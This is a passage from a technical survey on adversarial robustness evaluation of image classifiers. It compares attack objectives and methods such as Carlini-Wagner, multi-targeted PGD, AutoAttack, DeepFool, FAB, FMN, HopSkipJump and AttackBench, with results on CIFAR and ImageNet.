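In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks. Their attack minimised the Euclidean size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the objective. For each image, they tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value. The table shows their results on 1,000 handwritten digits, with a change of variables that keeps every pixel within its permitted range. The "average case" uses a random target class, and the "worst case" uses the target class that was hardest to reach.

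| Objective | Average case: success | Average case: mean distortion | Worst case: success | Worst case: mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy towards the target | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
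| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

Cross-entropy was the worst of the four objectives that always succeeded in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, needing 25% more distortion than the logit margin. They conclude that it was the worst of all seven, but the other three failed on about half of the images. The mean distortions for those three look good because they cover only the successful attacks, which are the easier ones. With the hardest targets, the probability margin's mean distortion fell from 3.22 to 2.93 as its success rate dropped to 18%.

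The comparison also shows that an objective can have the right sign and still work poorly in a search. The probability margin and the logit margin have the same sign for every input, because softmax keeps the order of the classes, but the probability margin succeeded 44% of the time and the logit margin 100%. When a network is almost certain, a small change in the input hardly changes its probabilities but still changes its logits.

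Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to the constant c. Near the clean image, a poor objective has a tiny slope, so the search makes no progress unless c is huge. Close to the boundary, they measured a slope about 500,000 times larger, and there, with the same c, the size of the perturbation no longer affects the search. This explanation fits an objective based on the target class's probability, but it is less convincing for cross-entropy towards the target, whose slope stays large when that probability is tiny.

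The fifth objective is also puzzling, because its printed formula, −log(2p_t − 2), takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The intended formula is probably −log(2p_t), which is cross-entropy minus a constant. This objective did nearly as well as the logit margin. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using logits instead of probabilities, but weak evidence against cross-entropy.

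### Following the wrong rival

A search that lowers the margin can fail because each step reduces the true class's lead over only the current rival, the highest-scoring wrong class. Suppose a classifier has a single input x, which starts at 0 and which an attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The true class leads the second class by 0.2 − 0.1x and the third class by 0.5 + 0.6x. At x = 0 the second class is the rival, and it gains when x increases, so the search moves to x = 1. The margin there is 0.1 and the prediction is still right. The third class would be ahead by 0.1 at x = −1, but the search misses this because the third class becomes the rival only when x is below about −0.43.

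Gowal and colleagues use an example of this kind to motivate multi-targeted search, which runs one search for each wrong class t to lower z_y − z_t. In their example, a margin search from two random starting points succeeds 75% of the time, or 25% in a more extreme version, while two targeted searches always succeed.

They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. When an error was possible, the margin search with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the wrong classes could overtake the true one. Robust classifiers usually have few wrong classes that can do so, so the margin search is weakest on these models, where strong tests are most needed.

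Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and a convex budget such as a max-norm or Euclidean one, one search per wrong class always finds an error if there is one. Each logit difference is a linear function of the input, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. This result covers the linear classifier of Robey and colleagues, on which even a perfect cross-entropy search failed.

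Deep networks are not linear, but adversarial training makes them more nearly linear around each image. Gowal and colleagues compared multi-targeted search with the best ordinary PGD attack they could find by tuning, giving both the same number of gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, multi-targeted search reduced the accuracy of a model by Madry and colleagues to 44.05%, against 44.51% for PGD. For a model trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. Extra random starts hardly helped PGD.

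The order reversed on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and multi-targeted search to 88.43%. That model was much less linear near its test images, so using the computation for more random starts with one objective worked slightly better. Croce and Hein also found an exception on MNIST. With the DLR loss, targeted Auto-PGD was stronger than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models for colour photographs, by up to 12.5 points, but the untargeted version was stronger on six of nine MNIST models. Their comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which ran on nine target classes while the untargeted attack had only five restarts.

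### What the lowest logit difference proves

Robey and colleagues give a guarantee that does not require a linear classifier and does not hold for cross-entropy. Their Proposition 1 uses the lowest value of z_y − z_j over all wrong classes j and all perturbations within the budget. If this value is negative, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error. If it is not negative, no perturbation within the budget does. This follows because a prediction is wrong exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class.

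The guarantee applies to the true minimum, which a gradient search on a deep network may not find. The search can stop at a point where every small step raises the value, even if a much lower one exists elsewhere within the budget. A negative value therefore proves that the model can fail, but a search that ends at a positive value does not rule out failure.

Robey and colleagues present Proposition 1 as an extension of the theorem by Gowal and colleagues to nonlinear models, but the proposition describes where the best perturbation lies, while the theorem shows that a search will reach it. Proposition 1 is also not a reason to prefer separate searches to a single search on the margin, because the lowest margin within the budget is the same for both. The reason to run separate searches is practical, since a single search can follow the wrong rival class.

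Robey and colleagues derive an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack) from the proposition. BETA maintains one perturbation for each wrong class. At every step, it computes the gradient of the logit difference (the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's) at each perturbation, updates the perturbation and projects it back within the budget. After the last step, it selects the perturbation with the largest logit difference.

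They tested BETA on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. After 30 steps per class, its estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.03 to 0.17 points above those of AutoAttack, a set of attacks that needs much more computation. On the best model, robust accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. But targeted Auto-PGD with the same 30 steps did better than BETA on eight of the models and equally well on the ninth. BETA's strong results therefore seem to come from searching class by class, which both attacks do. Strong leaderboard models are also a fairly easy test for an attack, since a model with badly masked gradients would not normally reach the top of the list.

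BETA needs more gradients per image as the number of classes grows. Running it for 30 steps takes 270 gradients per image with ten classes and 29,970 with 1,000 classes.

### Three targets instead of all of them

Targeting only a few wrong classes avoids most of this computation. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, rank the wrong classes by their scores on the clean image. Their attack first lowers the logit difference for the highest-ranked class. If that fails, it tries the next one, stopping at the first misclassification or after a fixed number of classes. The standard version uses Auto-PGD's step-size rule and tries up to three classes with 20 steps each, so it needs at most about 60 gradients per image, however many classes there are.

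Attacking only a few target classes is nearly as effective as attacking all of them. On CIFAR-100, attacking three targets achieved 99.5% of the result of attacking all 99, in 3.1% of the time. On a CIFAR-10 network, the whole attack took about 3% as long as AutoAttack, with comparable results.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the logit difference needs rescaling. They attacked one CIFAR-10 model with 20 steps of PGD, using seven versions of the objective. The plain difference produced 5,219 errors on the 10,000 test images, and the version with the targeted-DLR denominator produced 5,078. The plain version succeeded on 143 images where the DLR version failed, and the reverse happened on only two. The DLR denominator depends on the input, so its gradient, which involves classes other than the target, changes the direction of the step. Dividing by a fixed number could not have made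 this difference, because it would have left the signs of the gradient unchanged.

### How much the choice of objective matters

In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison on 43 models, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 49.46% with the margin as the objective, close to the 48.53% with DLR and well below the 54.00% with cross-entropy. The differences were very small for models trained to resist Euclidean perturbations.

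DLR's lead over the margin comes from a few unusual models. The margin was 21 points worse than DLR on one model and never more than 5 points better. On most other models the margin has a small advantage. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran Auto-PGD on 19 CIFAR-10 models, and the margin was stronger than DLR on 16. The largest exception was a model by Jin and Rinard whose logits are all close to zero. Its accuracy under attack was 52.33% with cross-entropy, 47.78% with the margin and 21.33% with DLR. DLR is therefore useful mainly in case a model has unusual logits.

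Cross-entropy beat both other objectives on four of the 19 models, by at most about one point. An evaluator cannot tell beforehand which models these will be.

The 2026 version of Le and colleagues' paper gives newer figures for one ResNet-18 on each of three image datasets. The max-norm budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack and the running time in minutes.

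| Attack | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 58.39% (5) | 33.55% (5) | 29.36% (7) |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 57.61% (5) | 28.85% (5) | 27.34% (7) |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01% (2) | 27.90% (2) | 25.66% (5) |
| AutoAttack | 55.54% (104) | 27.68% (45) | 25.26% (50) |

The minimum-margin attack estimated robust accuracy to within half a point of AutoAttack on all three models, in 2% to 10% of AutoAttack's running time. Cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by 2.9, 5.9 and 4.1 points relative to AutoAttack. The two larger gaps are on the datasets with more classes, where cross-entropy has more wrong classes to spread its weight over. But there is only one model for each dataset, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the gap is smaller with 1,000 classes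 than with 100.

### Why AutoAttack combines objectives

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for new defences, runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, untargeted, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, with 100 steps for each of the same number of target classes.
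- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack thus uses 1,900 steps of the gradient attacks and 5,000 queries on an image if every attack fails. If the first attack succeeds, it uses far fewer, because it does not run the others on that image.

The attacks are combined mainly because each one fails badly on some model. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell short of the best of the four. The largest shortfall was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Targeted DLR was the most reliable. Its largest shortfall was just under 12 points, on a defence with discontinuous outputs where Square Attack did best.

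Attacks with similar results can also break different images. On one CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, targeted DLR left 33.61% accuracy and FAB left 31.19%, but only 29.35% of the images survived all four attacks. Croce and Hein kept the untargeted cross-entropy because it is widely used and worked best against randomised defences, even though targeted DLR was stronger on all 28 of their deterministic CIFAR-10 models with max-norm budgets.

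Croce and Hein chose these four attacks by judgement, whereas Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, select attacks with an algorithm called AutoAE. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack, with a number of steps, that breaks the most additional images per additional step. Suppose the set already contains an attack that breaks 50 of 100 images. A second attack that breaks 48 of the same images adds nothing, while one that breaks only 20 images adds 15 if 15 of them are new. If both would add the same number of steps, AutoAE picks the attack that breaks 20.

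Each addition can only become less valuable as the set grows, so the greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the success rate of the best possible set with the same number of steps. This guarantee applies to the model and images used to build the set, but not to other models, where results matter more to an evaluator. Liu and colleagues built one set for max-norm budgets and one for Euclidean budgets, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences. The sets matched or beat existing combinations on all but one defence and gave the lowest known robust accuracy for 29.

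### Changing the objective during a search

An attack can also combine objectives within a single run. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) divided 100 steps of PGD into equal stages and switched objectives between them. Each stage starts where the previous one ended, so switching adds no steps. They tested this on 25 models, with a fixed step size and no random start. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models under each attack.

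| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy, then margin | Margin, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 52.24 | 52.59 | 53.55 | 50.29 | 52.63 |
| GAIRAT, CIFAR-10 | 66.67 | 60.40 | 60.59 | 59.78 | 60.37 |
| Addepalli, CIFAR-10 | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.97 | 51.45 | 51.86 |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100 | 33.17 | 30.84 | 32.34 | 29.43 | 30.83 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 32.64 | 32.64 | 33.16 | 30.00 | 32.66 |

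Starting with cross-entropy and switching to the margin beat the best single objective on all 25 models. The average gain was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin to DLR brought almost no gain, which suggests that the improvement comes from combining objectives with different gradients. The margin alone was stronger than DLR on every model.

Antoniou and colleagues found that the search moves further after switching from cross-entropy to the margin, and so explores more of the budget. This is plausibly because cross-entropy first brings several wrong classes closer, and the margin search then targets whichever is easiest to reach. A search that used the margin from the clean image onward would have stayed with the first wrong class it targeted.

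Other ways of varying the objective give similar results. GAMA-PGD adds a term to the margin and gradually removes that term, while the MD attack uses only one of the margin's two logits for the first half of its steps. Alternating three objectives was stronger than GAMA-PGD on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 models and stronger than the MD attack on 13, with 100 steps and matching step sizes. All but one of the differences were below half a point.

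Schwinn and colleagues changed the objective in another way, after noticing that untargeted attacks push images into only a few classes. For example, attacked images of cats are mostly misclassified as dogs, and cars as trucks. Their loss, called Jitter, first rescales the logits and converts them to probabilities. It then adds random noise, which varies the class the search favours, and measures the Euclidean distance from the ideal output, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a given probability of the true class, this distance is greater when one wrong class has all the remaining probability than when several share it.

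Auto-PGD was stronger with Jitter than with cross-entropy, the margin or DLR on all 19 models. On the Jin and Rinard model, rescaling the logits reduced accuracy under cross-entropy from 52.34% to 18.29%, changing to the Euclidean distance brought it to 18.13%, and adding the noise brought it to 7.54%. However, no value of the Jitter loss marks the class boundary, so an attack that uses it still has to check the predicted class separately. Without the rescaling and the noise, Jitter's distance is still slightly higher for the harmless perturbation A of the cat photograph (0.76) than for B (0.74).

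## Searching for the nearest class change

The attacks so far fix a budget and look for as much harm as possible within it. An attacker can also fix the harm and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The goal here is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the loss matters only if the search uses it as a guide. Szegedy and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner, minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and an objective for changing the class, so they had to repeat the search with many different weights. Later attacks avoid the weight by estimating the distance to the class boundary.

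### The distance to a straight boundary

For a linear classifier, this distance has an exact formula. Suppose the true class y leads a wrong class k by z_y − z_k, and let w be the weights of class y minus those of class k. A perturbation δ changes the lead by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If δ has an Lp norm of r, it can reduce the lead by at most r times the dual norm of w, for the same reason that the dual norm of the gradient gave the largest loss rise. To bring the lead down to 0, r must therefore be at least

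distance to class k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

and some perturbation of exactly this size reaches the boundary. The nearest class change lies at the smallest of these distances over all wrong classes. Here is an example with two pixels, in which the classifier correctly predicts cat.

| Wrong class | Cat's lead | Weight difference | Euclidean distance | Max-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
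| Dog | 1.0 | (3, −4) | 1.0 / 5 = 0.200 | 1.0 / 7 = 0.143 |
| Fox | 1.5 | (0, 8) | 1.5 / 8 = 0.188 | 1.5 / 8 = 0.188 |

Dog is the rival class, but in the Euclidean norm the nearest class change is to fox, because the gap between the cat and fox scores shrinks faster as the input moves. The perturbation (0, −0.188) makes those two scores equal and widens the gap between cat and dog. In the max norm, the nearest class change is to dog, with the perturbation (−0.143, 0.143).

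Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both the lead and the weights by 10, so the distance stays the same. The linear classifier of Robey and colleagues has a lead of 1 and a weight difference of (1, −1), so the formula gives a distance of 1/√2, the Euclidean budget at which an error first becomes possible.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this formula repeatedly to a network. A network's logits are not linear in the input, so the gradient of the lead replaces the weight difference, and the distance becomes an estimate that holds only near the current point. DeepFool works as follows:

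1. Compute the true class's lead over each wrong class and the gradient of that lead.
2. Divide each lead by the dual norm of its gradient and choose the class with the smallest result.
3. Move to where the boundary with that class would be if the network were linear.
4. Repeat until the predicted class changes, then lengthen the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

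On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 2.3% of the image's length and took 1.1 seconds per image to compute. The method of Szegedy and colleagues needed 2.4% and more than 50 seconds per image. The fast gradient sign method needed 12%, but this comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage because the method used one perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. It also spreads its changes over every pixel, which makes the Euclidean length large.

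Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Suppose the margin after moving a distance t in some direction is 2 − t − t², which reaches 0 at t = 1. At t = 0 the margin is 2 and its slope is −1, so DeepFool moves to t = 2. The prediction there is wrong, so the search stops at twice the distance needed to reach the boundary in that direction.

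### The fast adaptive boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linear estimate but continue after the first success. This is the FAB attack that later became part of AutoAttack. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Estimate the nearest boundary at the current point, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the point on this estimated boundary closest to the current point, and the one closest to the original image, both within the permitted pixel range.
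3. Move to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly. The second point pulls the search back towards the original image, with a weight of at most 0.1 in most of the experiments.
4. If the prediction is now wrong, record the point if it is the closest so far, then go back 10% of the way to the original image.

After the last iteration, FAB makes three quick checks on the line between the original image and the best point, in case the boundary is a little closer.

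Without the overshoot, FAB also reaches t = 2 first in the example with the margin 2 − t − t². It then goes back to t = 1.8, where the margin is −3.04 and the slope is −4.6, and its new estimate of the boundary is t = 1.14. The next round starts from t = 1.03 and gives t = 1.0002.

The estimated distance does not depend on the scale of the logits, so neither does the attack. Croce and Hein show the benefit on a defended CIFAR-10 network with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The network kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

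Croce and Hein also compared FAB with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, five budgets per norm and 100 restarts for each attack. In the Euclidean norm, average robust accuracy was 35.57% under FAB and 44.94% under PGD, but in the max norm the figures were almost equal, at 45.47% and 46.07%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was stronger by about one point in both norms. FAB saves time because a single run covers all five budgets. On CIFAR-10 it took 12,093 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 31,900 for PGD. Each FAB iteration needs a gradient for every class, which is slow when there are many classes, so they also offer a version that targets one wrong class at a time.

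### The fast minimum-norm attack

The FMN attack of Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, is closer to PGD. It takes ordinary gradient steps to lower the margin, but changes the budget ε before every step:

- If the prediction is right and the search has not yet found an error, FMN sets ε to the current size of the perturbation plus the estimated distance to the boundary.
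- If the prediction is right but the search found an error earlier, the budget is probably only a little too small, so FMN raises it by a small fraction.
- If the prediction is wrong, FMN records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far and lowers ε by the same fraction.

With a fraction of 5%, a budget of 0.20 rises to 0.21 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.19 after a wrong one. The search then takes one gradient step and rescales the perturbation to the new budget. It crosses back and forth over the boundary while moving along it towards the original image. The fraction and the step size shrink over the run, so the swings get smaller.

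On the CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues, the median max-norm distance after 1,000 queries was 0.034 for FMN and 0.038 for FAB with one group of settings for all images. With the best settings for each image, the medians were 0.032 and 0.033, so FMN's advantage here is mostly that it needs less tuning. FMN is also faster, at 25 milliseconds per query against 85 for FAB, and came within 10% of its final distance after 22 queries, against 50 for FAB. Its advantage in distance was larger in the L1 norm, where the medians were 3.04 for FMN and 4.79 for FAB even with the best settings for each image. Pintor and colleagues found FMN slightly weaker than a competing attack on some robust MNIST models, possibly because those models have flat regions around the clean images. A later variant, *HO-FMN* (2024), adds an automatic search for the settings and starts with no limit on ε, so that the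 first steps are unrestricted.

### Searching with labels alone

DeepFool, FAB and FMN all need gradients. An attacker who can see only the predicted label learns almost nothing from small perturbations of the clean image, but at the boundary about half of all small perturbations change the label. Label-only attacks therefore start from a misclassified input and approach the original image from the far side of the boundary.

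*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from random noise that the classifier does not assign to the original class. At each step, the attack proposes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image the same, followed by a small move towards that image. It keeps the new point only if the label is still wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the label wrong, the boundary curves too sharply for the step size, so the attack takes smaller steps.

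The Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model, but it needed far more computation. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A forward pass computes a prediction, and a backward pass computes a gradient. The last column gives the median of the mean squared change per pixel value.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Squared change (× 10⁻⁷) |
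|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 | 0.75 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 | 2.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1.0 |

Masking gradients doesn't stop the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use them. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, on which the fast gradient sign method failed completely. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were similar in length to those for undefended networks on MNIST, but about 50% longer on CIFAR-10, where the squared distance more than doubled. They nonetheless describe the distances as fairly similar.

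The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every answer, including the failures, to estimate the direction in which the boundary faces. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run a binary search on the line between the current wrong point and the original image, to find a point almost on the boundary.
2. Nudge this point in many random directions, 100 at first and more later. Multiply each nudge by +1 if the label is wrong and by −1 if it is right, and average the results.
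3. Move in the average direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.

Suppose the nudges (1, 0) and (0, 1) give wrong labels, and (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give right ones. Reversing the signs of the last two and averaging all four gives (0.5, 0.5), which points away from the region of right predictions. Four nudges give only a rough direction, but the estimate improves with more nudges. Chen and colleagues prove that it approaches the true direction if the nudges are small and the starting point lies on the boundary.

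The next table gives the median Euclidean distance for untargeted attacks on two ResNets. The middle row shows results for the label-only attack by Cheng and colleagues.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | ImageNet: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
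| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

An evaluator who stops a label-only attack after 1,000 queries could thus overestimate the distance on ImageNet by more than a factor of ten. Targeted attacks are even harder. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, its median distance was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.96.

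*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly along either one. It tests both at the same distance, and if only one produces an error, that direction is better.

### What a score adds

The attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also works without gradients, but it uses the model's scores, so it has a loss to lower. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives this loss as the margin. The attack works within a fixed budget and does not look for the nearest class change. At each step, it changes a randomly placed square of pixels, using the full budget, and keeps the change if the loss falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022).

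If a square reduces the margin from 1.0 to 0.8, Square Attack keeps it and continues from there. An attacker who sees only labels would see the same label before and after. This is why Square Attack can start at the clean image, while label-only attacks must first find a misclassified image and then stay near the boundary. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier max-norm attack of its kind.

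Losing the scores explains only part of the gap between 16,000 and 1,200,000 forward passes, because the Boundary Attack also lacks gradients. AutoAttack limits Square Attack to 5,000 queries per image, which gives a rough idea of what an attacker can do with scores but no gradients.

### From distances to a curve

A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new budget, but an evaluator who has a distance for every input can compute robust accuracy at all budgets. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of inputs whose distance exceeds it. Göpfert and colleagues plot the error rate, which is one minus robust accuracy, against the budget and call the result a robustness curve.

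Suppose an attack on model A finds distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 for five inputs, in units of 1/255. The first distance is 0 because the model gets that input wrong even without a perturbation. Robust accuracy is then 80% for budgets below 2, 60% from 2 up to 5, 40% from 5 up to 9, 20% from 9 up to 14, and 0 from there on. If the attack finds no error for an input, that input should get an infinite distance so that it counts as robust at every budget.

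The curve is an upper estimate of robust accuracy because an attack may miss the smallest perturbation that changes the class but cannot find one smaller than the true minimum. If the fourth input's true distance is 6 instead of the measured 9, robust accuracy at a budget of 7 is 20%, while the curve shows 40%. An evaluator can tighten the estimate by running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each input.

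Now suppose model B has distances of 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8.

| Budget (in 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% |
| 14 | 0% | 0% |

B is more robust at small budgets, and A is more robust at large ones. No single average shows which is better overall, because A has the higher mean distance (6.0 against 5.6) but B has the higher median (6 against 5).

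Curves cross when one model has many inputs at a moderate distance from the boundary and the other has some very close to it and some far away. Göpfert and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the class, and many weak features, each with a faint signal. A classifier that averages the weak features is very accurate on clean inputs but loses its accuracy once a max-norm budget reaches twice the strength of that signal. A classifier that uses only the strong feature makes more errors on clean inputs but keeps its accuracy up to a budget of 1, so it becomes the more accurate of the two as the budget grows.

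The choice of norm can also change the shape of a curve. For a linear classifier with two classes, Göpfert and colleagues prove that a different norm only stretches or compresses the curve. With a nonlinear boundary, a curve that drops all at once in the Euclidean norm can fall in several steps in the max norm. The cat, dog and fox example, where the nearest class depended on the norm, suggests that with three classes the shape can change even for a linear classifier.

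### AttackBench

Papers that introduce attacks usually differ in the models and amount of computation they use for testing. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. To include fixed-budget attacks, they ran each one at up to ten perturbation budgets, doubling or halving the budget and then narrowing it by binary search.

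Nobody knows the true smallest distances, so they used the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. The score, called optimality, compares areas under the curves of robust accuracy:

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the best distances)

Here ε₀ is the budget at which the best distances bring robust accuracy to zero. For model A, suppose the best known distances are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14. The clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 14, so their product is 11.2. The area under the curve equals the mean distance, which is 6.0. An attack that finds 12 instead of 9 has a mean distance of 6.6 and scores (11.2 − 6.6) / (11.2 − 6.0), or 88%.

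The table shows the best attack of each type on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five models.

| Norm | Best search for the nearest change | Best fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD for L0, 66.7% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD for L1, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | PDPGD, 90.8% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% |

DDN is the Euclidean attack from which FMN developed. PDPGD alternates between updating the perturbation and updating the weight on the class-change condition, while σ-zero is designed to alter as few input values as possible. FMN scored 90.8% in the Euclidean norm, two points behind DDN. On ImageNet, σ-zero and DDN again led in their norms, and versions of Auto-PGD led in the other two. Some of the benchmark's creators also designed σ-zero and DDN, but the fixed query limit and shared best distances gave them little opportunity to favour their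 own attacks.

One widely used library's version of DeepFool scored only 40.6% in the Euclidean norm and 46.8% in the max norm. In the max norm, one implementation of FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four CIFAR-10 models but 0.6% on the fifth, whose outputs are discontinuous in the way described earlier. A linear estimate of the boundary is useless on such a model. Croce and Hein describe FAB as resistant to gradient masking, but it resists only masking caused by the scale of the logits. FMN scored 81.1% on the fifth model.

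The implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. Auto-PGD scored 97% on ImageNet in the max norm with one library's code and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that the library used the DLR loss and the original used cross-entropy. The loss alone probably can't explain the 58-point gap, since the original code came within 0.1 points of first place on CIFAR-10.

The low scores may be unreliable. One faulty version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradients and fooled the models only on images they already misclassified. By the definition it should score 0, but in the Euclidean norm it scored between 56% and 71% on the CIFAR-10 models. The leading attacks succeeded on almost every image, so this flaw in the scoring should hardly affect their order.

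### When to fix the budget instead

A search for the nearest class change suits an evaluator who has no particular budget in mind or wants the whole curve. If a claim concerns one max-norm budget, such as 8/255, a fixed-budget search is usually better because it uses all its steps at that budget and can stop at the first error. The best max-norm attacks in AttackBench were fixed-budget attacks.

Fixed budgets also suit randomised classifiers, against which a perturbation should go well past the boundary instead of stopping at the nearest class change.

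The distance also doesn't measure how confident a mistake can become, because at the nearest boundary the true class only ties with a wrong one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a perturbation can produce an error at 99% confidence has to search further within the budget, guided by a loss.

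## Sharing one perturbation or one budget over many predictions

The searches described so far treat each input separately. If such a search keeps raising the loss after the prediction has become wrong, it wastes only the extra steps. This matters much more when many predictions share one perturbation or one budget, because the search may then raise the loss on wrong predictions instead of changing those that are still right.

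Each prediction has a total weight of 1 − p_y in the gradient of a summed cross-entropy, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true class. A correct prediction with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.01, while a wrong prediction that gives the true class 1% has a weight of 0.99. The search direction therefore depends mostly on predictions that are already wrong.

### One perturbation for every image

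A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every image, for example because there is no time to run a search for each new one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, measured its success by class changes. They fixed a budget and a target, such as changing the predicted class of 80% of a set of images, and built up the perturbation as follows:

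1. Start with no perturbation and go through the images one at a time.
2. If the current perturbation already changes the image's predicted class, skip the image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the class boundary. Add it to the shared perturbation and project the result back within the budget.
4. After each pass through the images, stop if the share of changed classes has reached the target. If it has not, start another pass.

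Because of the second step, the attack skips any image whose class has already changed. Perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images with a max-norm budget of 10/255 changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of predictions, depending on the network, on the 50,000 validation images, which the attack had not used. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the predictions of each of the five other networks.

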